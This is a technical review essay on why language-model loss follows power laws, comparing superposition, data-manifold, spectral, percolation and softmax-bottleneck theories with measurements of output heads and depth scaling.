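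In weak superposition, as Liu and colleagues define it, the network drops features and the ones it keeps hardly overlap. Without weight decay, a network below the critical width also drops features, but it still packs many into each dimension, about 38 in the example above according to the formula. Its loss comes largely from omitted features, as in weak superposition, but the cut-off is far beyond rank m. If the cut-off stayed at a fixed multiple of m, the exponent of the omission formula would remain α − 1 and only the constant would fall. However, that exponent requires α above 1, where the distinction between stored and dropped features starts to become less clear.

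Strong superposition, on the other hand, no longer depends on a special optimiser. For equal frequencies and E = 1, the formula puts the critical width at about 7 for 1,000 features and about 9 for 10,240. These figures are rough because E is not large, but nearly all the networks that Liu and colleagues trained were wider. With nearly equal frequencies, most of those networks would probably have stored every feature even with an ordinary optimiser. The narrowest of the large networks has a width of 8, close to the transition, which may help explain why two of their three loss curves bend at the narrow end.

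Whether a language model stores all its features depends on how many it has and how many are active at once, and nobody knows either number. If each input activated 100 out of a million features, the formula would give a critical width of about 920, within the range of real models. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarkar and Deka (2026), who trained narrow networks to imitate a language model and found that the loss would not fall below a floor when the width was below a threshold of the same form.

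## Loss from coarse resolution: data-manifold and spectral theories

The omission and overlap accounts start from a list of features, while another group of theories starts from a function that the network has to approximate. This function varies smoothly with the input, and a network with few parameters can approximate it only coarsely.

### Cells on a surface

A data manifold is a lower-dimensional surface in the space of possible inputs, and its intrinsic dimension d is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of two, although it sits in three-dimensional space. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a trained network maps its inputs onto such a surface, keeping only what matters for its task, and uses its parameters to divide the surface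 into small cells.

Suppose the surface is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and N parameters allow N cubic cells. Each cell then has a side of

s = N^(−1/d)

The simplest model gives one constant answer in each cell. Its error is proportional to s, so its squared error is proportional to s², or N^(−2/d). A better model uses a linear function in each cell. This follows the slope of the true function and misses only its curvature, so the error is proportional to s² and the squared error to s⁴:

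L − L∞ ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

A network of ReLU units computes a function made of linear pieces, so Sharma and Kaplan predicted that α_N = 4/d, which is 1 on a four-dimensional surface and 0.1 on a 40-dimensional one. The linear pieces can far outnumber the parameters, but the network cannot adjust them independently. Cross-entropy has the same exponent because its excess over the floor depends, to leading order, on the squared errors in the predicted probabilities.

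This argument works without a power law in the data, since the inputs can lie evenly over the surface. It therefore does not fit what Liu and Gore call the mainstream view, that a power law in the loss comes from a power law in the data. The data still determine the exponent, through d.

The exponent 4/d is a lower limit, because functions with a simple structure are easier to approximate. If the function is a sum of parts that depend on separate coordinates, a network can approximate each part independently, and the part with the most coordinates sets the exponent.

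### Implied and measured dimensions

An exponent of α_N implies a dimension of 4/α_N. Kaplan's 0.076, fitted without a floor, gives 53, the figure Sharma and Kaplan used. The corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348, which, like the theory, describes the reducible loss, gives 11.5. Videau's two fits with interaction have exponents of about 0.13 and 0.23, which give 31 and 17.

The cell argument is hard to apply to real models if the data surface has 53 dimensions. Dividing each axis in half would require about 9 × 10¹⁵ cells, while Kaplan's largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. With one cell per parameter, each cell would span two thirds of the surface along each axis, and a linear function might not be accurate over that distance. With 11.5 dimensions, the same model would have about six cells along each axis, which is more plausible.

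The theory would be circular if the exponent were the only evidence for the dimension, so Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension separately, using distances between activations in the last hidden layer. Their method compares the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as r^d, so the second neighbour is more than x times as far away as the first with probability x^(−d). The probability that it is more than twice as far away is a quarter in two dimensions and about one in a thousand in ten. Fitting this distribution to the measured distance ratios gives d.

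In Sharma and Kaplan's main test, a fixed random network (the teacher) computed a function of between 2 and 19 inputs, and other networks (the students) learned to imitate it from unlimited data. Across this range, 4/α_N was close to the dimension measured in the students. When they replaced the squared error with the error raised to a power p, the exponent changed to about 2p/d, as the cell argument predicts. They also added the outputs of two or three teachers, each with its own three inputs. The measured dimension was then roughly the sum of the separate dimensions, but the exponent stayed near the value for a single teacher.

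These results support the theory well, but the setting was designed to meet its assumptions. The evidence from images is weaker. Small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs, matched the prediction, but even the smallest ones overfitted somewhat, which makes their exponent uncertain. The power laws were less clear on three other image datasets.

For language, Sharma and Kaplan took 10,000 activation vectors from the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, each at the last token of a different text, and measured a dimension above 90. This is consistent with 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, but far from the equality that held for the students. The true dimension may be even higher, because the measurement is reliable only up to about 20 dimensions and usually comes out too low beyond that. The gap is wider with the Chinchilla exponent, for which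 equality would require a dimension of 11.5.

Treating 4/d as a limit also makes the theory hard to refute, because any large measured dimension is consistent with it. A single dimension may not describe the surface at all. Activations from one 1,024-token passage gave a dimension of only about 7, which Sharma and Kaplan took as a sign that the surface looks different at different scales.

They did not know why the match failed. They suggested that the true function might have a special structure, as with the added teachers, or that a Transformer might superimpose several manifolds in the same activations, making the measured dimension larger than the true one. The second suggestion is close to the idea of superposition, but they used it to explain a faulty measurement and not as a source of loss.

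### Bottlenecks and the exponent of 1

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reasoning to the amount of data. With D training examples on a d-dimensional surface, the distance from a new point to the nearest example is proportional to D^(−1/d). If a large network fits every example and varies smoothly between them, the loss again follows a power law with an exponent proportional to 1/d. The paper calls this scaling resolution-limited, whether the scarce resource is parameters or data. It calls the scaling variance-limited when the resource that grows is not the scarce one, and the exponent is then 1.

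| Scarce resource | What grows | What the loss approaches | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Parameters | The floor | Depends on the data |
| Data | Data | The floor | Depends on the data |
| Data | Width | The loss of an infinitely wide network on the same data | 1 |
| Parameters | Data | The loss of the same network with unlimited data | 1 |

The third row is also an inverse width law. As networks trained on a fixed, small dataset get wider, their predictions approach those of an infinitely wide network. At a finite width m, the predictions fluctuate around that limit depending on the random initial weights, with a variance proportional to 1/m. For a smooth loss function, the average loss then differs from its limiting value by an amount proportional to 1/m. Bahri and colleagues trained networks on roughly a hundred examples, with widths far above that number, and measured exponents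 close to 1 for several architectures, datasets and loss functions.

This law describes a different part of the loss from the one in the superposition account. It gives the gap between a finite network and an infinitely wide one trained on the same few examples, and most of the loss on new inputs can remain after that gap closes. In the toy model of superposition, the data are unlimited and width is the bottleneck. Bahri and colleagues predict that the exponent in this resolution-limited case depends on the data, so a value of 1 would be a coincidence. They also consider this case closer to how people train networks in practice.

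*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) shows that a model can be in the resolution-limited and variance-limited regimes at the same time. In the linear models it analyses, the bottleneck resource always has a resolution-limited exponent, while the other resources have variance-limited ones.

### From surfaces to spectra

Linear models allow an exact derivation. Bahri and colleagues considered a target that is a weighted sum of many quantities, with random weights of the same typical size. Suppose the quantities are uncorrelated and rank them by variance. These variances are the eigenvalues λ_i of the covariance matrix, and the ranked list is called the spectrum. If λ_i is proportional to 1/i^α, a model that has access to the first N quantities misses only the variance of the rest:

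L ∝ Σ_{i>N} λ_i ∝ 1/N^(α−1)

This is again a sum over omitted features, but with variances in place of frequencies. Bahri and colleagues found the same exponent, α − 1, when they gave the model N random mixtures of all the quantities instead of the N most important ones, which no model is given in practice.

The spectrum also provides a link to the dimension of a surface. A linear model's features define a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and the kernel has the same eigenvalues as the covariance matrix. Think of the kernel as a sum of wave patterns on the surface. The number of patterns with frequencies up to k grows as k^d. If the weight of a pattern falls as k^(−(d+t)), where a larger t means a smoother kernel, the pattern of rank i = k^d has an eigenvalue proportional to

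1/i^(1+t/d)

The loss exponent α − 1 is therefore t/d, inversely proportional to the dimension, as in the cell argument. For general smooth kernels, t/d is the smallest value the exponent can take, and Bahri and colleagues assume that typical kernels reach it. A high-dimensional surface gives a flat spectrum, with α only slightly above 1, so the loss falls slowly.

Their tests on images suggest that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the task. Merging the 100 classes of an image dataset into fewer, broader ones left the data exponent of the loss unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it considerably. But for networks trained on standard image datasets, the relation between this exponent and the measured dimension was unclear.

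### A model with three sizes

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, kept the number of underlying features finite as well. Each input consists of n latent features, drawn from Gaussian distributions whose variances fall as 1/i^α. The target is a random weighted sum of all of them. The model sees N random mixtures of the features, with N below n, and learns a linear readout from D examples. With the best choice of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the loss closely followed

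L ∝ (1/N + 1/D)^(α−1) − (1/n)^(α−1)

When n is very large and D is much larger than N, this is approximately

L ∝ N^(−(α−1)) × [1 + (α − 1) N/D]

The bottleneck N has the exponent α − 1, and the remaining effect of finite data falls as 1/D. This one formula contains both kinds of exponent that Bahri and colleagues described.

The last term in the full formula marks the end of the power law. Once the smaller of N and D reaches n, the model has access to every latent feature, and the loss drops abruptly to zero if the targets have no noise. Language models have not shown such a drop, and Maloney and colleagues take this as a sign that n is still much larger than the sizes of the models and datasets in use. They suggest fitting their formula to future models to estimate n for language.

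The exponents for N and D are equal here, whereas in Hutter's model and the quantization theory the data exponent is smaller, at (α − 1)/α. The difference arises because each example in the Gaussian model contains every feature at some strength, while Hutter's learner sees only one feature per example. Each new Gaussian example therefore helps to determine one more direction.

In real data, Maloney and colleagues found that the spectra of CIFAR-10 images and of token embeddings from Wikipedia articles approximately followed a power law from about rank 10. For raw images, the power law cannot extend past rank 3,072, the number of input values, and no linear map can extend it further. A layer of random weights followed by a ReLU extended it, and adding more units extended it further. On this view, nonlinearity matters because it turns a limited set of inputs into many more useful features.

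### Fixed and learned features

In all these linear models, the features are fixed and only the readout is trained. The justification is that the weights of an extremely wide network can change so little in training that the network behaves like a linear model. Its features are the rates at which the output changes with each weight, so there is one feature per parameter. Neural tangent kernel theory describes this wide-network limit.

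Real language models learn their features, and the theories leave open how much this matters. Maloney and colleagues reason that feature learning is probably not essential, because random features already reproduce both the power law in one resource and the plateau that appears when the other runs short. That argument doesn't address the steepness of the curve, and Bahri and colleagues found that trained features scaled noticeably better than random ones. A spectrum computed from random features may therefore predict too small an exponent for a trained network. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025), which studies training through the neural tangent kernel, still calls the contribution of learning dynamics to scaling opaque and says it is unclear how the theoretical models apply to language models.

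### Separate clusters or one surface

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* connects the cell argument to the quantization theory through a model of the structure a dataset is likely to have. Brill models the possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid. Two neighbouring points are linked if the same function gives the right answers at both, and p is the fraction of neighbouring pairs that are linked. Brill treats the pattern of links as random, arguing that a general-purpose learner's input format has no special relation to the structure of the world.

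Percolation theory describes the clusters that random links produce. Below a critical value of p, every cluster is finite. The model has to learn a separate function for each cluster, and Brill identifies these functions with quanta. Above the critical value, a single cluster spans the grid and dominates the data, so the task is to approximate one function on one surface, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory.

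At the critical value, on a grid of six or more dimensions, the frequency of large clusters of s points is proportional to s^(−5/2), and each cluster has an intrinsic dimension of 4. Brill derives from this that the size of the kth-largest cluster is proportional to 1/k², which corresponds to a data exponent α of 2.

A model can also learn a cluster partially. Brill gives the model N degrees of freedom (quantities it can adjust independently) and assigns each one to the cluster where it reduces the loss most. A cluster that receives q of them contributes a loss proportional to its size times q^(−c/4), where c is 2 for piecewise-constant approximation and 4 for piecewise-linear. If clusters are easy to approximate, the loss depends on how many the model has begun to learn, and the exponent is α − 1 = 1. If they are hard, the loss depends on how closely the model approximates the largest ones,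 and the exponent is c/4. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so c is 4 and both exponents equal 1, which puts these networks at the boundary between the two cases.

Brill tested the formulas on simulated clusters, using a form of nearest-neighbour regression instead of a neural network. After Brill fitted a scale factor for each cluster, the losses matched the predictions over 50 sets of random clusters.

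The value α = 2 is open to question, however. Brill ranks clusters by the probability that a random point belongs to a cluster of at least size s, which is proportional to s^(−1/2). But a cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least as large. Since the frequency of clusters is proportional to s^(−5/2), this number is proportional to s^(−3/2), and the size of the k-th largest cluster falls only as 1/k^(2/3). With an exponent below 1, the sum over unlearned clusters no longer gives a power law. This cannot be settled from the simulations, because they grow each cluster outward from a starting point, which oversamples large clusters just as choosing a random point does.

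To compare the prediction with language models, we have to convert degrees of freedom into parameters, and Brill leaves the conversion open. If every parameter counts as one degree of freedom, the loss should fall as 1/N, much faster than in the Chinchilla fit. But a narrow layer can restrict a network's capacity however many parameters the other layers have, and the features a network learns may not be independent. Brill therefore also considers capacity proportional to width, in which case the loss falls as 1/m. Brill estimates that the width of the Chinchilla models grew as N^0.387, so the predicted parameter exponent is 0.387, close to the fitted 0.348. This is a conjecture, and the doubt about α applies to it too. It still shows that an inverse width law could arise without interference between features.

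### Do these theories assume weak superposition?

Liu and colleagues write that earlier work on scaling laws "implicitly assumed weak superposition". The papers they describe this way include one that they also cite for function or manifold approximation. Whether the description is correct depends on what each paper's theory assumes about features and width.

| Theory | Features | Role of width |
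|---|---|---|
| Cells on a surface | None, only a smooth function of position | Counts only as part of N |
| Linear models with random features | Uncorrelated quantities, all present in every input | Sets the number of mixtures, or counts through the parameters in very wide networks |
| Percolation clusters | Groups of inputs that share a function | Left open |

The claim does not fit the cell argument, which places no limit on what the hidden state can represent. A smooth surface of dimension d always fits into 2d dimensions without crossing itself, so even a 90-dimensional surface needs at most 180, and the small GPT-2 has a width of 768. The theory therefore assumes that the hidden state has room for everything, whereas in weak superposition the model drops features because it lacks room. Liu and colleagues assign function fitting to the Transformer layers and representation to the embedding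 table and the language-model head. On that division, the cell argument describes a different part of the loss from theirs. Their account begins with a problem that the cell argument leaves open, which is that a linear head may not be able to turn hidden states into accurate scores for 50,000 tokens, even when distinct inputs have distinct hidden states.

The linear models are a closer match because their loss has the same exponent as the omission formula, but their features overlap. In the model of Maloney and colleagues, each latent feature has a random vector in the N-dimensional space of mixtures. These vectors have nearly equal lengths and far outnumber the dimensions. By the measure φ½, with lengths suitably rescaled, this is strong superposition, yet the loss falls as 1/N^(α−1) rather than 1/N.

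The difference comes from the data. Take two independent Gaussian features with a variance of 1, and store only h = x_1 − x_2. The best estimates of the features are h/2 and −h/2, each with a mean squared error of 1/2. The total error is 1, the same as storing one feature and dropping the other. Sharing a dimension helped in the earlier example because one of the two rare features was usually absent, whereas Gaussian features are always present. The best estimate of Gaussian features from their linear mixtures is also linear, so adding a ReLU and a bias would not help.

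With many features, the best readout recovers those of high variance almost completely and loses most of those far beyond rank N. Maloney's formula implies that the loss from random mixtures is about 1.9 times the loss from keeping the best N directions when α is 1.5, and 2.5 times when α is 2, but that both losses scale with the same exponent. The spectral theories therefore have the same scaling as weak superposition but a different geometry. They omit sparsity and a nonlinear readout that can exploit it.

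## What the output layers of language models show

Nobody can list the features of a language model, so Liu and colleagues use vocabulary tokens in their place. Each token's row in the language-model head, which can be measured in any open model, serves as W_i, and n is the size of the vocabulary. In their slides, they call this a "naive mapping".

The rows of the toy model's weight matrix both write features into the hidden state and read them out, whereas the head of a language model only reads the hidden state. The Transformer layers produce that state, which has to encode a probability for every token in the vocabulary rather than a short list of tokens that are present. The comparison can still be useful, but each inference from the toy model to a language model needs its own evidence.

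### From squared error to cross-entropy

Liu and colleagues connect the toy model's squared error to a language model's cross-entropy by expanding the cross-entropy for small overlaps. They assume that the layers process the text without error and that row length does not change with width. A simplified version of the calculation shows why they need both assumptions.

Suppose the next token is certain to be i, and the layers work perfectly, so that the hidden state h points exactly along row W_i. Let all rows have the same length, and let s = ‖W_i‖‖h‖ be the score of the right token. Write o_ij for the overlap of rows i and j after scaling both to length 1. Token j then has the score s o_ij, and the loss is

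L = ln(1 + e^(−s) Σ_{j≠i} e^(s o_ij))

When s o_ij is small, e^(s o_ij) is approximately 1 + s o_ij + s²o_ij²/2. The middle terms cancel in the sum if positive and negative overlaps balance. (A component that all rows share does no harm, because softmax depends only on differences between scores.) With r = (n − 1)e^(−s), the result is

L ≈ ln(1 + r) + [r/(1 + r)] × (s²/2) × ⟨o²⟩

where ⟨o²⟩ is the mean squared overlap. The first term would remain even without any overlap. The second is proportional to ⟨o²⟩, and therefore to 1/m if the rows spread out as they do in the toy model.

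This gives an inverse width law only if s stays constant as the width changes. Fixed row lengths do not guarantee that, since s also includes the length of the hidden state. The condition matters because increasing s reduces the loss far more than increasing the width does. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, raising s from 10 to 12 cuts the first term from 1.19 to 0.27. If s could grow without limit, the loss would approach zero at any width where no two rows point the same way.

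In real text the next token is rarely certain. A model that gave one candidate an ever higher score would have a very large loss whenever a different token followed, which presumably keeps s finite. But the derivation is simplest when there is a single right answer, and in that case only a fixed length forces the loss to follow 1/m. When several tokens are plausible, the hidden state has to be at the correct distance from many rows at once, which the expansion above does not describe.

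### Row lengths and overlaps

Liu and colleagues measured the heads of four openly available model families: Meta's OPT, OpenAI's GPT-2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Pythia. The models ranged from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. None of the heads had rows of near-zero length. A toy network in weak superposition has many such rows, one for each dropped feature, so by this criterion the language models store every token.

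Row length is a weaker sign that a token is well represented in a language model than that a feature is in the toy model. In the toy model, a feature with a zero row leaves no trace in the hidden state, so the network cannot recover it. In a language model, a token with a zero row would score zero in every context, but softmax would still give it some probability, often too much if the token is rare. To suppress a rare token, the model needs a nonzero row that points away from most hidden states. A row of ordinary length may therefore belong to a token that the model has mainly learned to avoid, and may be little evidence that the model can predict the token when it does occur.

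Liu and colleagues scaled the rows to length 1 and found a mean squared overlap of roughly 1/m. If the rows filled only k of the m dimensions, the mean would be at least about 1/k, so wider models do spread their tokens over the extra dimensions. The result is also close to the smallest possible value, the Welch bound. With 50,257 tokens and a width of 1,600, that bound is 0.000605, while random directions average 0.000625.

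Random and perfectly regular directions both give overlaps of about 1/m, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their slides, so the overlaps are weak evidence of what caused them. An untrained model normally starts with random rows, so its head follows the 1/m law before the model has learned anything. Its loss at that point is about ln n, or 10.8 for 50,257 tokens, whatever its width, so a head can have the predicted overlaps while its loss does not depend on them. Training could have crowded the rows into a few dimensions, which would have contradicted the superposition account, but it did not.

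Some overlaps are also useful. The words "big" and "large" fit many of the same contexts, so their rows should point in similar directions at any width. If such overlaps made up much of the total, the mean squared overlap would level off as models grew. Liu reports no sign of this in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, an essay that combines the superposition work with two related papers. Liu infers that either interference is still large compared with real correlations between tokens, or models need many more features than they have dimensions.

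That inference is fairly loose, because the average covers all pairs of tokens and most pairs are unrelated. Suppose each of 50,000 tokens had an overlap of 0.5 with ten others. Those pairs would add only 0.00005 to the mean squared overlap, which is less than half of 1/m at a width of 8,192. If each token had fifty such neighbours, they would add 0.00025, about twice 1/m, and the levelling off would be obvious. So the measurements rule out large groups of similar tokens but not small ones.

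The 50,000 rows still overlap in a space of several thousand dimensions, even though the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with dimension. According to the slides, the exponential result counts how many directions fit under a fixed limit on overlap, while the scaling argument tracks how much overlap remains among a fixed number of directions as the space grows.

Liu and colleagues also measured token frequencies in text and found an exponent α near 1. At that value, only the strongly superposed toy networks had a power-law loss. If tokens are the right features to count, a language model's loss should therefore be roughly proportional to 1/m.

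### Two estimates of the width exponent

To test this, Liu and colleagues evaluated the four families on four collections of text: WikiText, C4, the Pile and BookCorpus. They fitted the formula

L = C/m^α_m + L_ft

where L_ft is a separate floor for each combination of family f and text t. There are 16 floors, and all the data share the constant C and the exponent α_m, which makes 18 fitted parameters. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04.

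Separate floors make sense because the families divide text into tokens differently and were trained on different data, so their losses are not directly comparable. But the shared constant is a strong assumption, because it requires a GPT-2 model and a Qwen2.5 model of equal width to have the same width-dependent loss on every collection, even though Qwen2.5 was trained on far more text. GPT-2 comes in only four sizes, with widths from 768 to 1,600. Over such a short range, a high floor with a large exponent gives nearly the same curve as a low floor with a small exponent, so the other families must largely determine the common exponent.

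The estimated exponent of 0.91 is about two standard errors below 1, the value that strong superposition predicts. The standard error does not cover the choice of formula, and as in the fits of loss against parameters, a different treatment of the floor could move the exponent by more than 0.04. For 50,000 tokens, the omission formula gives a slow logarithmic decline, with an average slope of about 0.35 on logarithmic axes between widths of 768 and 8,192. Even so, the estimate is much closer to 1 than to 0.35.

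The second estimate comes from the Chinchilla models. Liu and colleagues found that the number of parameters in these models grew with width as m^2.52, with an uncertainty of 0.03 in the power. The reducible loss falls as 1/N^0.35, so in terms of width the exponent is

α_m = 2.52 × 0.35 = 0.88 ± 0.06

This agrees with 0.91, but it does not independently measure the effect of width, because the factor of 2.52 depends on how the Chinchilla team chose to shape its models. Since N is approximately 12m²ℓ, that factor means the depth ℓ grew roughly as m^0.52. The same parameter exponent would have converted to 0.70 if the team had kept depth fixed, or to 1.05 if depth had been proportional to width.

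The result also depends on the parameter exponent, which is uncertain. Videau and colleagues obtained about 0.23 on their own runs with a formula in which model size and data interact. That would correspond to a width exponent of 0.58 for models with Chinchilla's proportions. The stated error of 0.06 includes only the errors within one formula.

Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, so in both estimates any loss that falls with depth will also appear to fall with width. In the trilogy essay, Liu addresses this by fitting Chinchilla data with separate terms for width, depth and data, and finds a width exponent of 0.98 ± 0.08. Differences in data matter less within some families. The Pythia models, for example, all trained on the same amount of text, so the floor can absorb much of the loss from limited data. The amount of data varied across the Chinchilla runs, but Liu's fit has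 a term for it.

Even a width exponent of exactly 1 would not identify the cause, because averaging over many similar units also gives 1/m scaling, as does Brill's conjecture that a network's capacity to learn clusters is proportional to its width. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the head but do not identify what makes the loss scale throughout the network. They recommend testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the statistics of the features change.

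### The head as a bottleneck

An older theory also blames narrow heads for some of a small model's error, but it is about rank instead of overlap. Imagine a table A of the true log-probabilities of the next token, with one row for each context and one column for each token. The model's version of an entry is

ln P(token j | context) = W_j · h − ln Z

where h is the hidden state for that context and Z is the sum that makes its probabilities add up to 1. Across all contexts, the dot products form a table of rank at most m, because each is a combination of m numbers. The term ln Z is the same for every token in a row of the table, so it adds at most 1 to the rank. If A has a rank above m + 1, no choice of weights can reproduce it exactly.

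This is the softmax bottleneck, which Yang and colleagues described for recurrent networks. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) restates their theorem and argues that the rank of A can be extremely high, because contexts vary widely and the vocabulary is much larger than the width.

The theorem shows that some error is unavoidable but does not give its size. The error may be small, because a table of very high rank can still be close to one of low rank. The best approximation of rank m keeps the m strongest patterns in the table and drops the rest, and its squared error is the sum of the dropped patterns' squared strengths. If the squared strength of the i-th strongest pattern falls as 1/i^α, the squared error falls as 1/m^(α−1). The rank account therefore uses the same mathematics as omission, with an exponent that depends on the statistics of language.

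An experiment that changes the head itself also supports the rank account. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) froze several pretrained language models and trained new heads of restricted rank on their hidden states, using about 150 million tokens. Performance became noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, in both small and large models. The paper concludes that the head may hurt narrower models, whatever the quality of their hidden states, but is probably not a major bottleneck for wider ones.

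This is hard to reconcile with the idea that interference between token rows causes most of the width-dependent loss. According to the corrected Chinchilla fit, about 0.2 of the loss of a model with five billion parameters and a width of 4,000 comes from its limited size. If all of that arose in the head and scaled as 1/m^0.88, restricting the head to a rank of 1,000 would increase this part of the loss to about 0.7 and raise the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) by about 60%.

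The simplified expansion gives a much smaller effect. For 50,000 tokens and overlaps of 1/m, its second term is at most about 36/m, whatever the value of s. This bound is 0.009 at a width of 4,000 and 0.036 at a width of 1,000. Going from the larger width to the smaller would therefore raise perplexity by less than 3%, which could easily go unnoticed. On this estimate, overlaps between token rows cause a loss proportional to 1/m, but it is less than a twentieth of the loss from the model's limited size.

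The estimate is crude because it covers only the case where one next token is certain. Interference may hurt performance more when the head has to rank several plausible tokens. The restricted heads could also use whichever 1,000 dimensions worked best for hidden states that the full-width layers had already computed, whereas a model of width 1,000 has to do all its processing in 1,000 dimensions. But if a wide model performs well with a narrow head, most of the benefit of its width probably comes from the processing before the head.

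### Features inside the layers

The superposition account is compatible with this result, because a model has to represent not only tokens but also grammar, topics, facts about people and places, and whatever else helps it predict the next token. These features share the hidden state in every layer. Interference between them could cause a loss proportional to 1/m that measuring the head would not detect.

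The measurements do not directly support the account in the intermediate layers, which Liu and colleagues did not measure, as Shi and colleagues note. The head's weights give one direction per token, but inside the layers researchers have to estimate both the features and their directions from the model's activations. Liu acknowledges in the trilogy essay that nobody can yet estimate how many features a language model needs. Without that number, we cannot tell whether a given width is above or below the critical width of Guo and colleagues, or whether the abstract features are frequent enough to keep the exponent near 1.

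In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the main evidence for superposition. In passages quoted by the newsletter thezvi, he proposes that a neuron which seems to combine unrelated concepts usually responds to one concept and its offshoots. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought he defined a single meaning too loosely and called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The claim changes very little for output layers, because it concerns individual neurons, while superposition concerns the directions of features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains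 how a neuron can respond to several features without any superposition. GPT-2 XL has 50,257 token rows in 1,600 dimensions, so the rows have to overlap whatever its neurons mean. Each layer also has 6,400 neurons that write into the same 1,600 dimensions, so even if their meanings are clear, their directions must overlap if most of them represent different things. If Cammarata is right, his work weakens the older argument that neurons with mixed meanings are a sign of superposition, which was one reason to expect superposition inside the layers.

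### When width reaches vocabulary size

If token overlaps cause the loss, the power law should end once a model's width equals the size of its vocabulary, because every token can then have its own dimension and the error from overlap disappears. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* attributes this prediction to Liu and colleagues.

The geometry supports a version of this. The smallest possible mean squared overlap, (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), is zero at m = n. For a large vocabulary it is approximately

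(1/m)(1 − m/n)

so the decline becomes steeper before the end. On logarithmic axes, its local slope is 1/(1 − m/n), which is 1.11 when the width is a tenth of the vocabulary and 2 when it is half. This part of the loss would therefore fall faster than a power law and then vanish, leaving the losses that have other causes. The softmax bottleneck would disappear at about the same width, because a table with n columns cannot have a rank above n.

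Current models are far from this point. The largest Qwen2.5 model has 72 billion parameters, a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. A model as wide as that vocabulary, with the proportions of the Chinchilla models, would have more than a hundred trillion parameters, so nobody can check the prediction by scaling up existing designs.

Vocabulary size may also be the wrong limit. If the experiments with restricted heads are a good guide, the head stops being a serious constraint at a width of about 1,000, well below the vocabulary size. If interference between abstract features matters more, the loss could keep falling as 1/m well after the width passes the vocabulary size, since there may be many more such features than tokens. A trained head would probably not make all its rows perpendicular even if the width allowed it, because similar tokens benefit from similar rows.

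A smaller vocabulary would make the prediction much easier to test. A model that predicts text one byte at a time has only 256 possible next symbols, which is less than the width of even the smallest GPT-2. Its head can give every symbol a row perpendicular to all the others, so overlap need not cause any loss. If the loss of such models still fell as 1/m at widths well above 256, overlap in the head could not be the reason.

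## From width to parameters: the parts played by depth and training time

Chinchilla's exponent of about 0.35 describes how loss falls with parameters, so even an exact inverse width law would not explain it. The parameter count, N ≈ 12m²ℓ, depends on both width m and depth ℓ. A loss proportional to 1/m therefore falls as 1/N^(1/2) if depth stays fixed and as 1/N^(1/3) if depth grows in proportion to width. The width law does not explain why depth should grow with width. If loss depended only on width, the model with the lowest loss for a given number of parameters would have a single, very wide layer.

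Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND arithmetic operations, so predicting loss from compute also requires a law for how loss falls during training.

### Two ways to use extra layers

Each layer of a Transformer adds an update to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, asked what a model gains from more of these updates. A power law in depth follows more naturally if many layers do similar work than if they do different jobs in sequence, such as grammar first and meaning later. There are two ways that many layers could end up doing similar work.

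In the first, the hidden state follows a smooth path from input to output, and the layers are short straight steps along it. With ℓ layers, each step covers 1/ℓ of the path and misses its curvature by an amount of order 1/ℓ². If the errors of different layers are independent, they partly cancel, and their sum is of order √ℓ × 1/ℓ² = 1/ℓ^(3/2). Close to the best possible output, the loss grows as the square of the error, so

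L_depth ∝ 1/ℓ³

In the second, each layer makes its own noisy attempt at the whole transformation and contributes a fraction 1/ℓ of the result. The earlier averaging argument then applies, with layers in place of units, and gives

L_depth ∝ 1/ℓ

Doubling the depth cuts this part of the loss to an eighth in the first case and to a half in the second.

Liu and colleagues tested both cases by training small networks without attention to imitate a 128-layer network. The small networks had the same width but only 6 to 48 layers, so their error came from limited depth. When the layers of the 128-layer network had independent weights, its hidden state moved like a random walk, and the small networks' depth exponent was close to 1. When its layers all shared the same weights, the hidden state followed a smooth path and the exponent reached 3, but only after long training and with fairly flat output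 probabilities. Early in training, or with sharply peaked outputs, the exponent was still near 1.

That last result weakens the case for averaging, because an exponent of 1 can also come from a smooth path that the network has not finished learning. Liu and colleagues set the smooth account aside for language models because it predicts an exponent of 3 once training has converged. But next-token probabilities are often sharply peaked, and their imitators converged slowly under that condition. The directions of the updates are better evidence than the exponent.

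### What the hidden states do

Liu and colleagues measured those directions by running about two million tokens of web text through Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers. The first and last layers turned the hidden state by nearly a right angle, and each layer in between turned it by roughly 0.45 radians, or 26 degrees. This held for 99.6% of tokens. The others, mostly the first tokens of documents, stopped changing early. If layers did successive jobs of increasing difficulty, many easy tokens should have stopped changing early too. In deeper Pythia models, the middle layers turned the hidden state less on average, with the angle roughly inversely proportional to depth. Qwen2.5 and OPT models behaved similarly, although the last few layers of OPT seemed to do something different.

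Both accounts predict small, even turns, but only the smooth-path account predicts that consecutive updates will point in nearly the same direction. In the language models, consecutive updates were only weakly correlated, as they were in the networks that imitated the random-walk network.

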